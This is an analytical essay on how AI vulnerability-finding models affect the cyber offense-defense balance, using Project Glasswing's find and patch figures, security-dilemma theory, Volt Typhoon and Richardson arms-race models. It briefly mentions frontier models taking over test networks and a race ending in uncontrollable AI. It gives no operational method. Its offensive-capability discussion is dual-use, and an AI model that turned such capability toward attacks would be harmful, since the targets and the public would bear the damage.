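Writers have often expressed the balance between attack and defence as a single ratio, such as three dollars of attack to overcome one dollar of defence. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) object that this assumes the ratio stays the same when both sides spend more. In their models, more spending by both sides first favours the attacker and then the defender, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling, or OD-scaling.

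At low levels of effort, two random searches seldom find the same flaw. If each side finds 1% of the thousand flaws, attackers hold ten, and the defenders' work removes on average only 0.1 of those. Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that finding flaws in order to fix them does little to reduce what attackers have, and Garfinkel and Dafoe agree with him when effort is low. At high levels of effort, defenders have found nearly every flaw, so hardly any remain that only attackers know about.

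They found the same pattern in land warfare. An invader facing a thin defensive line can mass its troops at a weak point and break through, but not once the defender has enough troops to hold the whole front. Their example is the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that did not cover the Belgian border, probably in part because of the cost. Germany attacked through this gap in 1940. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might have closed the gap.

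Garfinkel and Dafoe treated better AI tools as equivalent to more investment by both attackers and defenders. They judged the short-run effect ambiguous, but thought the tools would favour defenders in the long run if they could find a large majority of software flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones.

Their result depends on several assumptions, including that the two sides search independently. This is doubtful if both use the same model or similar ones, since they will tend to find the same flaws. Such overlap helps defenders. If each side independently finds half of 1,000 flaws, 250 stay open to attack. None do if both find the same half and defenders patch them all in time. But overlap does almost nothing for defenders who are shut out. If attackers find 90% of the flaws and defenders find 10%, 810 stay open when the searches are independent and 800 when attackers find every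 flaw the defenders do.

The model also leaves out the new flaws that come with new code and sometimes with patches. And it assumes that defenders keep investing too. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that an attacker who invests will gain an advantage over a company that does not, whatever the scaling result implies for a company that does. An organisation that lags can therefore stay close to the 810 while the average defender gets safer.

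### When fixing is slower than finding

So far *d* has been the share of flaws that defenders both find and patch, but AI has sped up finding much more than patching. If defenders find a share *f* of the flaws and patch a share *p* of those in time, then *d* = *f*·*p*, and the number left open is 1,000·*a*·(1 − *f*·*p*).

| Share that each side finds | Defenders patch all they find | They patch half | They patch a tenth |
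|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 95 | 99 |
| 50% | 250 | 375 | 475 |
| 90% | 90 | 495 | 819 |

Slow patching makes little difference when both sides are weak, but it removes most of the defenders' protection when both are strong. Defenders who patch half or less of the flaws they find never reach the point at which better models make them safer, so the danger keeps rising as both sides improve. Defenders who find 90% of the flaws but patch only a tenth of these are slightly worse off, at 819, than those who find 10% and patch them all.

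### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic tried to give defenders the better model, Mythos Preview, first. In an update dated 22 May, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company said it expected other developers to have equally capable models soon and wanted maintainers of the most important software to have a head start. About 50 partners were using the model by then. The Next Web later put the number at about 150 organisations, including NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, in more than 15 countries.

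According to Anthropic, the partners found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity in the first month. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

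Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and whose maintainers are often volunteers. A possible flaw usually goes to one of six outside security firms, which try to reproduce it and judge how serious it is. The firm or Anthropic then reports it privately to the maintainers, who have 90 days to fix it before the details become public. Some maintainers asked for unchecked reports instead. By 22 May, the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of those it rated high or critical, and found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were high or critical.

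Fixing the flaws went much more slowly. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, recorded that as of 22 May the company had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers, of which 97, or 6%, had been patched. On 2 November, Anthropic (2026) gave totals of 5,087 reported and 629 patched, or 12%. The patched share doubled, but the number of reported flaws still unpatched tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

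In May, Anthropic could reasonably say that most maintainers were still within their 90 days. That explanation was weaker by November. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws reported by 22 May, about three in five of those reports would still have had no patch more than five months later. Some of these were never going to lead to a patch, because they were false alarms, duplicates or flaws that the maintainers chose not to fix. Anthropic also said that it probably undercounts patches issued without a public notice. But it acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to slow down.

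Outside checks found less than Anthropic claimed. In June, VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, counted 27 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic claimed 88 security advisories. Garrity (2026) examined the ledger again for VulnCheck nearly five months after the launch. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* reports 202 fixes in the ledger, while Anthropic's dashboard gave 421. The ledger reveals details only after a disclosure period ends, which may explain part of the gap, but Garrity also found other totals that did not match.

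He also compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude had called 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. His most striking figure, that only 0.8% of findings had a fix, is less informative than it sounds, because it divides the fixes by all 26,153 candidates, most of which nobody had yet checked or reported. VulnCheck sells competing assessments of which vulnerabilities matter, but the severity figures come from Anthropic's own records.

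The security writer Bruce Schneier was harsher in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He complained that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was withholding the details needed to check its account, and he denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. AISI's independent tests show that Mythos Preview was ahead of the other models tested at attacking simulated networks. That is a different skill from finding flaws in source code, so the tests don't settle his last point.

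Putting these patch rates into the formula gives a rough guide. Suppose Glasswing let defenders find 90% of the thousand flaws while attackers found 10%, and defenders patched 12% of their finds. Attackers would then have about 89 unpatched flaws to use, almost the same as the 90 they would have if both sides found 10% and defenders patched everything they found. If attackers caught up and found 90%, the number would rise to about 803. On these figures, nearly all the safety during a restricted release comes from keeping the model away from attackers rather than from patching. The head start helps only if patching speeds up before attackers get a comparable model.

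### Skills and organisation

Flaws in open-source projects are unusually hard to fix quickly, because Anthropic finds them and somebody else, often unpaid, has to fix them. Companies that repair their own code can move much faster. Anthropic reported that customers of Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and proposes fixes, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in the tool's first three weeks. They used Claude Opus 4.7, a model available to the public.

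The contrast fits Rebecca Slayton's argument in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) that no single balance holds for cyberspace as a whole. She argued that the balance depends on the skills of the particular organisations involved and on how well they manage complicated technology. On this view, giving the same model to Mozilla and to a hospital could shift the balance towards defence at Mozilla and hardly change it at the hospital. Slayton wrote before models could do much of the skilled work. AI may reduce the skill needed to search for flaws, but somebody still has to test the patch, schedule the downtime and persuade users to install it.

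The more recent case for the attacker starts with costs. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), published by the think tank CNAS, notes that the most powerful AI capabilities need a lot of computing each time somebody uses them. Defenders may be unable to afford that across all their systems, while an attacker can concentrate on one part. If so, defenders may never reach the high levels of coverage at which Garfinkel and Dafoe's model favours them. CNAS also warned that AI could automate whole attacks at machine speed. The Zero Energy attacks cost only a few hundred dollars each, which is affordable for an attacker, but a large company could also pay for the same kind of test on many of its own networks.

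Aspen Digital looked for changes in threats, vulnerabilities and consequences across cyberspace, and concluded that defenders may finally be gaining momentum, especially in software security. Mozilla has gone further and argued that AI could eventually end the era of zero-days, as HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports. A browser maker has good reason to believe this, because it controls its own code, employs people to fix it and can send updates straight to its users.

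The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because the optimistic evidence comes mainly from organisations that write software, while the pessimistic arguments are mostly about organisations that have to defend a lot of software written by others. In Jervis's table, Mozilla is probably moving towards the top right, while many hospitals and small firms are in the top left and may stay there for years. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that asking which side AI favours is probably not very useful, since the aim in either case is to push the balance further towards defence. That is sensible advice for a government choosing policies, but a rival deciding whether to build a model still has to guess whether attack or defence has the advantage in its own case.

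Jervis observed that states feel pressure to use weapons early if an enemy could destroy those weapons in their bases. A secret exploit has a similar weakness, because it stops working wherever somebody patches the flaw it relies on. As defenders use AI models to find more flaws, an attacker with a stockpile of exploits has more reason to use them soon.

### Signalling defensive intent

If rivals cannot tell a defensive model from an offensive one by looking at it, the holder might try to show its intentions in some other way. This works only if an aggressor would lose a lot by sending the same signal.

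Restricted release is a weak signal by this standard. It keeps a dangerous model away from criminals, and Anthropic gave up sales by limiting access, but an aggressor would also keep its best weapon to itself and its friends. Restriction for either purpose looks much the same to a state without access, and Chinese complaints of exclusion were one result. The policy can also change. According to the programme's page, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), security professionals could apply from 6 October 2026 for one of three levels of access to the company's most capable models, with less restrictive safeguards. Wider access makes the programme look less like a closed alliance, but it also gives more people a model they could use for attacks.

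Anthropic's other reported work weakens the signal further. The Next Web, citing TechTimes, reported that about six of the company's engineers were adapting Mythos inside the National Security Agency, an American intelligence agency, and that the model could be used against networks in countries including China and Iran. The report is second-hand and relies on unnamed sources, but a Chinese planner could give less weight to Glasswing's defensive purpose without being sure the report is true.

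Published fixes are a better signal because they eliminate flaws an aggressor would want to exploit. Once a maintainer issues a patch, the flaw is useless against anyone who installs the patch, including the discoverer's enemies. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes a way to make such disclosures easier to check. For each finding on its ledger, the company publishes a hash, a short code computed from the full description. Anyone who later sees the description can recompute the code and confirm that the company hasn't changed the text since publishing the hash.

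The ledger cannot show that the list is complete. On 2 November it had 7,349 entries, about a fifth of the number of candidates that Claude models had produced. Anthropic says that people can check only so many, which is very likely true, but an outsider cannot tell a backlog from a stockpile. A discoverer that wanted to attack could also use a flaw for weeks before reporting it.

A third possibility is a tool that only produces patches, so that it repairs a program without writing an exploit for it. Jervis describes a similar idea from before the United States entered the First World War, when Woodrow Wilson wanted to arm merchant ships only with guns at the stern, so that they could defend themselves but not start a fight. A patch-only tool could still help attackers, because a patch shows roughly where the flaw was, and anybody can submit open-source code that other people are running.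 A tool that accepted only code its user owned would be harder to misuse. Even then, the restriction would apply only to customers, while the developer and any government it worked with would still have the full model.

An operation is easier to classify as attack or defence than a capability is. *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace*, published in Lawfare, describes the American military's disruption of a Russian ransomware network before the 2020 election as more clearly defensive than Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on Iran's nuclear enrichment. Observers could draw that distinction because both operations had already happened, whereas a rival has to decide whether to build its own model before there is any such operation to judge.

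## The security dilemma: why a precaution can look like a threat

A state responding to a rival's model before anyone has used it must guess what the rival wants. Madison's argument depends on this uncertainty. The security dilemma explains how two states can come to threaten each other even when neither wants to attack.

### Fear without an aggressor

The political scientist John Herz gave the dilemma its name. *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (Herz, 1950) describes groups that live side by side without any authority above them. Each group fears that the others may attack or dominate it, so it acquires more power to be safe. This makes the others less secure and leads them to prepare for the worst, which starts a "vicious circle of security and power accumulation" even if no group wants conquest.

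The historian Herbert Butterfield developed a similar idea in *History and Human Relations* (1951), but he put more weight on what leaders fail to understand. They know their own aims are peaceful, and they cannot feel the fear they cause in others. Booth and Wheeler (2008), in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, contrast this with Herz's view that the basic choice in social life was to "kill or perish". On Herz's account, even leaders who understood each other perfectly would have reason to arm, because no one could protect them if the other side changed its mind. Understanding would help a great deal on Butterfield's account, but he doubted it was possible and, according to *'To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place'* (2008), an article on Herz, saw no prospect of leaders overcoming their mutual suspicion.

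In plain rivalry, by contrast, one side does mean harm. Booth and Wheeler call this a strategic challenge, and argue that once a state has concluded that its rival is a definite threat, it no longer faces a dilemma and only has to decide how to defend itself. The state may be mistaken about its rival. Two peaceful states can then arm against each other and both end up less safe.

Their example of the difficulty is Britain in the mid-1930s, when the government did not know what the new Nazi regime wanted. Confronting Germany might inflame a nationalism that the Treaty of Versailles had stoked, while accepting German rearmament might leave Britain behind in an arms race. To the British government, this looked like a security dilemma. We now know that Hitler wanted a war, so the conflict was plain rivalry rather than a security dilemma, but the British had to choose a policy before they could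 know his intentions.

### Reassurance or firmness

Jervis described two opposite ways to get this choice wrong in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In the spiral model, a state punishes or threatens a rival, hoping it will behave better, but the rival is frightened, not greedy, and becomes more hostile. The first state concludes that it was too mild and threatens again. In the deterrence model, a state makes concessions to a rival that really is an aggressor. The rival takes them for weakness, demands more, and may ignore a later warning even if it is serious.

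Suppose a rival trains a cyber-capable model soon after we do. We should reassure the rival if our model frightened it, but be firm if it wants to use its own model to extract concessions. The build-up looks the same in both cases, so we could choose the wrong policy and make the situation worse.

*The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, an MIT OpenCourseWare teaching handout on Jervis's chapter, gives several conditions for choosing between the two models. Firmness is safest against an aggressor that knows it is one, because such a state will read any concession as weakness. Firmness is more dangerous against a state that believes its demands are legitimate, even if they aren't. Concessions are also riskier when the rival is strong, or when its gains would let it take more later. This last condition probably favours firmness in AI, because developers use their current models to help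 build the next ones, so a rival that gains a lead may be able to extend it.

The handout also offers a psychological explanation for spirals. People tend to think that circumstances forced them to act aggressively and assume that the other side knows this, so they see its reaction as unprovoked malice. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes use the term "spiral model" only for conflicts fed by misperception, and distinguish them from tragic spirals, which come from competition for security and can occur without any such mistake. Better communication could end a spiral based on misperception, but it would do much less for two states that understand each other's fears and still cannot rely on each other's promises.

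### Three premises and their weak points

The security dilemma arises only when states are uncertain about each other's intentions, the means of defence overlap with the means of attack, and waiting to learn those intentions is risky.

The premise that states are uncertain about each other's intentions is the hardest to deny. Booth and Wheeler point out that no government can fully know what another's leaders are thinking, that governments hide a lot and sometimes deceive, and that an aggressive government may replace a peaceful one. They cite Barry Posen's advice that states "must assume the worst because the worst is possible", and conclude that a peaceful state can never fully prove that its intentions are peaceful.

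A state can't be completely certain that its rival is peaceful, but it only needs the danger to be low enough that a precaution isn't worth taking. This is why Belgium can live next to a much stronger France.

The political scientist Charles Glaser argued in the 1990s that a state seeking only security can often provide this kind of evidence. It can accept limits on its arms, or buy forces that are useful mainly for defence. A state that wants to expand would give up much more by doing the same, so observers can infer something about a state's motives from these choices. In *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing: Why Security Seekers Do Not Fight Each Other* (1997), Andrew Kydd went further, arguing that security seekers can generally identify one another, partly because democracies debate their foreign policy in public. If he is right, serious conflict usually involves at least one state that wants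 more than security, and much of what looks like a security dilemma is rivalry.

Glaser and Kydd's argument seems to fit visible forces such as tanks and missiles well. It is weaker for AI models, because a developer can hide a model and a government can hide how it uses one. A state could announce that its intelligence services had no cyber-capable model, but outsiders would have little reason to believe it.

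The second premise, overlapping means, applies even to equipment that seems purely defensive. George W. Bush's administration said that its planned missile defences would protect the United States from small attacks by countries such as Iran and North Korea. Critics in Russia, China and elsewhere replied that the United States could destroy most of an enemy's missiles in a first strike and use the shield to stop the few that remained. Similarly, a country that had repaired nearly all the flaws in its own software could use a cyber-capable model against others with less fear of retaliation. This is a much weaker threat than a stockpile of exploits, though, and some of the repairs would protect the rival too, since both countries run a lot of the same software.

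Of the premises, the harm caused by delay varies most from case to case. If a state can wait for better evidence and still respond in time, uncertainty does little harm. A hospital cannot wait for proof that criminals have a new model, because by then they may have encrypted its records. But it can respond by patching its software faster, which threatens nobody. A state deciding whether to train its own frontier model has more reason to wait, unless it expects to fall too far behind to catch up.

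### How suspicious should a build-up make us?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, shows how much an observer should learn from a build-up. Suppose we think there is a 0.3 chance that a rival is aggressive. An aggressive rival would build a cyber-capable model with probability 0.9, and a peaceful one with probability 0.6, because the model is also useful for defence and for business. We then see it build one. The chance that it is aggressive becomes

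(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.69 ≈ 0.39

Out of 100 such rivals, 27 of the 30 aggressive ones would build, and so would 42 of the 70 peaceful ones. Only 27 of the 69 builders would be aggressive, so seeing a rival build raises the chance that it is aggressive from 30% to about 39%.

Now suppose the rival builds a model that few peaceful states would choose, such as one trained to attack power stations. If only 20% of peaceful rivals would do this, our suspicion rises to 0.27 / 0.41, or 0.66. We started with the same opinion of the rival in both cases, and it has a model in both, so the difference comes from the kind of model it built.

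| Chance that a peaceful rival builds | Suspicion if the rival builds | Suspicion if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.05 |

Most of what Anthropic did with Mythos Preview belongs in the 0.6 row, or even the 0.9 row, because a peaceful company had strong commercial reasons to train a model that was good at writing code. The reported work to adapt Mythos inside the National Security Agency (NSA) is closer to the 0.2 row, so a Chinese planner who believed the report should have learned more from it than from the launch.

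The right-hand column supports Glaser and Kydd. In the 0.6 and 0.2 rows, a rival forgoes something that aggressors almost always want but peaceful states often do without, and suspicion falls from 0.3 to 0.1 or less. This happens only if the observer can tell that the rival has really gone without it.

The 0.9 row shows how a spiral can start. A peaceful rival may be likely to build because we built first. Its decision is then no evidence of its motives, and our suspicion should stay at 0.30. But if we assume that everyone knows we are peaceful, we will overlook the rival's fear, as Butterfield described, and think a peaceful rival had no reason to respond. We will then put the chance that a peaceful rival builds at 0.2 instead of 0.9, and our suspicion will rise to 0.66.

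How suspicious we should be before matching a rival depends on the losses at stake. Suppose matching means a loss of 1 but prevents a loss of 10 if the rival is aggressive. If we count only these losses, we should match whenever suspicion is above 0.1, which covers every build-up in the table. But matching may also frighten a peaceful rival into arming further. If that means a further loss of 5 for us, then with suspicion *p* our average loss is 1 + 5(1 − *p*) if we match and 10*p* if we hold back, so we should match only when *p* is above 0.4. We should then match a rival that builds in the 0.2 form but hold back, by a narrow margin, when it builds in the 0.6 form.

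These numbers are invented, and the conclusion is sensitive to them. If the loss from an aggressor were 100 instead of 10, the threshold would be about 0.06 and the form of the capability would hardly matter. This is one reason people who expect AI to decide the balance of power between states tend to favour matching.

### Entering foreign networks to defend one's own

Buchanan (2017), in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, applied the theory to hacking and argued that two nations that don't want to harm each other, but don't trust each other, will often find it prudent to break into each other's systems. A state that wants the option of a cyber attack has to get into the target network long in advance and stay there. A state that wants only to defend itself also benefits from breaking in, because it can learn what its attackers are planning. The target finds the intrusion threatening in both cases.

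His best example comes from documents that Edward Snowden leaked from the NSA. The agency's defenders asked its hackers to help stop a Chinese hacking group they had code-named BYZANTINE CANDOR. The NSA hackers broke into five computers from which the group launched its operations. They found the source code of the group's tools and information about future targets, including biographies of senior White House officials. American defenders could use this to recognise and block later attacks.

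The intrusion was meant to be defensive, but a Chinese official who discovered it couldn't have known that. Buchanan compares it with stationing troops in a rival's territory to watch for an invasion. Those troops would improve the country's defences, but everyone would call their presence an invasion. States tolerate spying more readily than foreign troops, but a cyber intruder who is only collecting information can often use the same access to do damage later.

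The book has drawn serious objections, several of them in *Roundtable 10-6* (Nye, Kollars and colleagues, 2018), where reviewers debated it with its author. Rebecca Slayton argued that states break into networks for many reasons besides protecting their own. Chinese industrial spies wanted economic advantage, and the Stuxnet attack was meant to stop an Iranian nuclear weapon. She added that officials who stress the power of cyber attack are often asking for money and authority.

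Jon Lindsay doubted that the dilemma leads to escalation. He cited war games by Jacquelyn Schneider in which American officials and military personnel avoided cyber operations early in a crisis because they seemed too provocative, and later because conventional weapons seemed more effective. Hackers also have a reason to hold back, since an attack can expose the access they use for spying. Buchanan agreed that no state had yet answered a cyber attack with a military strike, but he was less confident that this would last. In 1998, senior American officials feared that intrusions into military networks were the prelude to a crippling attack by Iraq, but the intruders turned out to be three teenagers and a twenty-year-old.

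Lindsay has better evidence than Buchanan on escalation. But rivals can match each other's capabilities for years without fighting, and the two largely agree about that matching. Lindsay thought that something like a cybersecurity dilemma was probably "driving innovation and proliferation" in the contest between intelligence services.

Frontier models may weaken one part of Buchanan's argument. He thought states intrude early because a useful attack takes so long to prepare. If a model can take over an unfamiliar network in a day or two, as OpenAI's models did in AISI's Zero Energy test, a state may have less need to break in during peacetime, but it would need to have such a model ready. Its rivals could then face fewer provocative intrusions but more pressure to match the model. But a real power grid is likely to be harder to take over than an undefended test range, so states probably won't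 give up access they already have.

### Volt Typhoon and defending forward

In May 2023, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned that hackers working for the Chinese state had penetrated utilities, transport systems and other infrastructure in the United States and its Pacific territory of Guam. The campaign became known as Volt Typhoon. Statecraft & Strategy's *A Widening Chinese Challenge in Cyberspace* (2026) describes it as the moment when American policymakers, who had worried mostly about theft of intellectual property, recognised that China was preparing to use cyber attacks in a war.

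The choice of targets makes it hard to believe that Volt Typhoon was a case of Buchanan's dilemma, in which China broke in to protect itself and the Americans mistook this for preparation to attack. The NSA went into computers that hackers were using against the United States. But a water company's control system holds little information about American operations against China, so a state that only wanted warning of attacks would have little reason to enter it. In terms of the Bayesian example, few purely defensive states would choose this form of intrusion.

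Ferren, Segal and Doshi argue in *The Cyber Gap* (Council on Foreign Relations, September 2026) that China has placed malicious software in American water, energy, telecommunications and transport systems, and kept dormant access to them, to gain leverage in peacetime and cause havoc in a conflict. On this view, the coercion is deliberate and there is no misunderstanding to clear up. They recommend that the United States prioritize offensive operations against Chinese hacking campaigns and the infrastructure behind them, as the deterrence model prescribes.

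Chinese leaders may still regard this access as a precaution. They might want it to deter the United States from intervening in a war over Taiwan, much as a nuclear power threatens cities it hopes never to destroy. But a threat to civilian water supplies is meant to frighten, even if its ultimate purpose is defensive. Reassuring words from Washington would probably not persuade China to give up the access.

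American practice fits the dilemma better. In 2018 the Department of Defense adopted a policy of "defending forward", under which its cyber forces try to disrupt hostile activity at its source, usually a foreign network. US Cyber Command added "persistent engagement", which means contesting opponents continuously rather than waiting for a major attack. Some of these operations have had a fairly clear defensive purpose, such as the 2020 disruption of a Russian ransomware network. But a policy of constant activity in foreign networks gives Chinese officials a reason to expect American hackers in their own infrastructure, whatever the hackers are there to do.

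So a contest can have some features of a spiral even when one side is acting coercively. Ferren and colleagues acknowledge that American offensive operations have disrupted individual Chinese campaigns without meaningfully reducing China's capacity. More operations might do China real damage, or might persuade Beijing that it needs more access in return. Their proposals to harden American networks are safer, because better defences help against an aggressor without doing much to frighten a peaceful rival.

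### The dilemma applied to advanced AI

Recent writers have extended the theory from hacking to the competition for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work at least as well as the most capable people. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a race between the United States and China could leave the United States behind, start a war, or lead to AI that nobody can control. They think AI makes the balance of power unusually hard to judge. Governments can count planes and missiles, but tests of AI are imprecise, so two states might each believe they would win a war, and each might fear that the other was about to gain a decisive lead.

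They don't think a preventive attack is likely at present, because policymakers tend to treat superintelligence as science fiction and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. They also think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so they want the United States to invest in safety and avoid provoking a race. This advice follows from the spiral model and depends heavily on their reading of China. If China were racing in secret, American restraint would reduce the American lead without slowing anyone else.

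*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House, includes a disagreement about which premise causes the most trouble. Sarah Kreps thinks it is uncertainty. She expects the greatest danger during a long period in which states don't know how close their rivals are, and suggests that faster and more open development could make things safer. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed is itself the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument needs development to be open as well as fast, but competitors have reasons to be secretive. If they sped up in secret, they would run the risks Brundage describes and still not know how close their rivals were.

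James Fearon challenges the premise that delay is dangerous. He argues that even AGI could not reliably destroy a well-prepared enemy's nuclear forces or provide a perfect defence against them. If so, a nuclear power that came second would lose wealth and influence but remain safe from invasion, so it would have less need to match its rival at once. This is less reassuring for a country without nuclear weapons. Karl Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so a state might attack to prevent a rival from gaining an advantage that Fearon considers impossible.

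Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for instance through separate hardware or watermarks that others could check. In the Bayesian example, this would move the military form from the 0.6 row towards the 0.2 row. Rivals would be more alarmed than they are now by a state that built a marked military system, and less alarmed by one that kept to civilian models. However, a state could keep to civilian models and still have much of the capability its rivals fear.

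## Arms races: how one side's build-up feeds the other's

The security dilemma explains why a state may answer a rival's precaution with one of its own, but not how far the build-up will go. The two states might settle at a slightly higher level of arms, or they might keep building. An arms race is a competitive build-up in which each side's effort responds to the other's. The standard mathematical account comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a physicist who began writing equations for the causes of war during the First World War.

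### Richardson's equations

Call the arms of two countries x and y. Richardson proposed that they change over time as follows:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of each equation is how fast that country's arms grow. The reaction terms k and l measure how strongly each country responds to the other's arms. The cost terms a and b, which Richardson called fatigue, measure how much the expense of a country's own arms slows its build-up. The grievance terms g and h cover everything that makes a country arm regardless of what its rival has, such as a lost province. A country's grievance term is negative if the country is content.

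Suppose a = b = 1, g = h = 10, and both countries start with no arms. If they react equally strongly to each other, their arms stay equal, and growth stops when x = 10 / (1 − k). Time in the table is in years.

| Reaction (k = l) | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 30 years | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 18 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 39 | 63 | 95 | 100 |
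| 1.1 | 11 | 65 | 172 | 1,909 | no limit |

Raising the reaction from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the final level of arms by five, and raising it to 1.1 removes the limit. But after one year, the pair that will eventually stop at 100 has almost as many arms as the pair that will never stop. Somebody who watched only that year would have little idea which pair was in a runaway race.

### When matching settles down

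To see what decides the outcome, suppose two countries have stopped growing and the first permanently adds one unit of arms. The second eventually adds l/b units in response. The first responds to that with k/a times as much, which is kl/ab units. Every full round multiplies the increase by kl/ab again. The rounds shrink towards nothing if this number is below 1, so the build-up settles when

ab > kl

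and otherwise runs away. Where it settles, the first country has (bg + kh) / (ab − kl) units of arms, as the lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* show.

The two countries' reactions affect whether the arms race settles only through their product, so a weak reaction by one country can offset a strong reaction by the other. If a = b = 1, and the first country had k = 3 and the second l = 0.2, both sides' arms would still level off. With grievances of 10 on each side, the first would end up with 100 units and the second with 30.

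Madison's sentence about "corresponding precautions" requires only that k and l are above zero, so it is true both of the countries that stop at 20 and of those that never stop. Montesquieu's "public ruin" requires the stronger condition that reaction outweighs cost. Rival AI developers could therefore match one another without being in a spiral.

AI build-ups may be less restrained than those of armies were, because the income from a frontier model lowers a and b. Two rivals with k = l = 0.5 settle at a stable level when a = b = 1, but their build-ups grow without limit if sales reduce a and b to 0.4, because ab (0.16) is then less than kl (0.25). Some of that growth would come from customer demand, which belongs in g, rather than from a response to the rival.

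Richardson also showed that countries without any grievance can end up in an arms race, as the spiral model describes. If k = l = 1.1 and g = h = −10, both countries are content, and they disarm if they start below 100 units. If they start above 100, their fear of each other's weapons outweighs their goodwill and they arm without limit. He suspected that much of what people call aggressive intent is really defensiveness, which belongs in k and l.

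The equations include no limit on budgets, no decision to go to war and no foresight. Richardson said that they describe what people would do "if they did not stop to think". Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, adds that they do not specify what x and y are. These could stand for budgets, warships, the accuracy of missiles, or even hostility, so the model is easy to apply to AI but also hard to prove wrong.

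### Testing the model on military budgets

Richardson tested his equations on the years before the First World War, with France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. He assumed that the two alliances had the same reaction and cost so that he could add the equations. The model then predicts that the growth of the four countries' combined defence budget rises in a straight line with its size. That budget went from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913, and his four data points lay very close to a line. Its slope implied that reaction exceeded cost by 0.73 a year, which means a runaway race. He calculated that the goodwill between the alliances, which he measured partly by their trade, would have just offset £195 million of defence spending, slightly less than they spent in 1909.

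The fit is impressive but is weak evidence that the two sides were reacting to each other, because it rests on only four points and the summed budgets don't show who responded to whom. Between 1909 and 1911, France and Russia raised their spending by £12.5 million, while Germany and Austria-Hungary raised theirs by only £3.2 million. Germany's large increase came in 1913, which could be a delayed reaction, or Germany could have had other reasons. As Smith points out, two countries that each expand under pressure from their own arms industries will produce the same exponential curve as two that are reacting to each other. So will two countries that are both responding to a third.

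Later researchers tried to estimate k and l separately, by checking whether one country's spending helps predict the other's. Smith concludes that evidence for stable equations of this kind is limited. The results depend heavily on choices such as the exchange rate, the time lag and what else the researcher controls for. Someone who tries enough combinations can usually find one that confirms what they already believed.

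India and Pakistan provide the strongest evidence for the model. Researchers found a fairly stable pattern of action and reaction in their military spending from 1962 to 1997, but it seems to have broken down afterwards, about when both countries became nuclear powers. Even the earlier pattern is open to dispute. *Determining Military Expenditures* (Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith, 2008) mentions an alternative approach, based on how hostile the two countries were to each other, under which the apparent race disappears. The paper also reports that many studies, using various methods, found no clear evidence of a race between Greece and Turkey.

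India and Pakistan seem less alike when we compare their weapons rather than their budgets. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) found that Pakistan was building missile systems to deter an Indian conventional attack, while India was mainly strengthening its nuclear deterrent against China. Both may have been racing, but towards different goals. A country's military spending can therefore follow a rival's for years without the country matching the rival's weapons.

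### Neighbours' spending

Collier and Hoeffler (2002), in *Military Expenditure*, got clearer results from a larger sample of 161 countries over five-year periods from 1960 to 1999, with 563 complete observations. They controlled for war, the risk of civil war, income, population and democracy. For every extra percentage point of GDP that a country's neighbours spent on their forces, the country spent about 0.6 points more on its own.

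From this they calculated an arms race multiplier of 1 / (1 − 0.603), or about 2.5. If a war between two neighbours, for example, gives each a reason to spend an extra point of GDP, each will end up spending 2.5 points more, because each also reacts to the other. If only one has such a reason, the same equations imply that its spending rises by about 1.6 points and its neighbour's by about 0.9. In Richardson's terms, kl/ab is about 0.36, well below 1. On average, then, neighbours respond strongly to each other, but their spending levels off.

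This is the best support in the budget studies for Madison's claim that readiness spreads. But it is a correlation between neighbours, who often face the same crises at the same time, and Collier and Hoeffler acknowledge that governments unsure of what they need may copy the country next door. Their results also changed somewhat with their methods. In 2002 they found that development aid had no effect on military spending, but in *Unintended Consequences* (2007) they found that it was an important influence. Neighbours' spending mattered in both versions.

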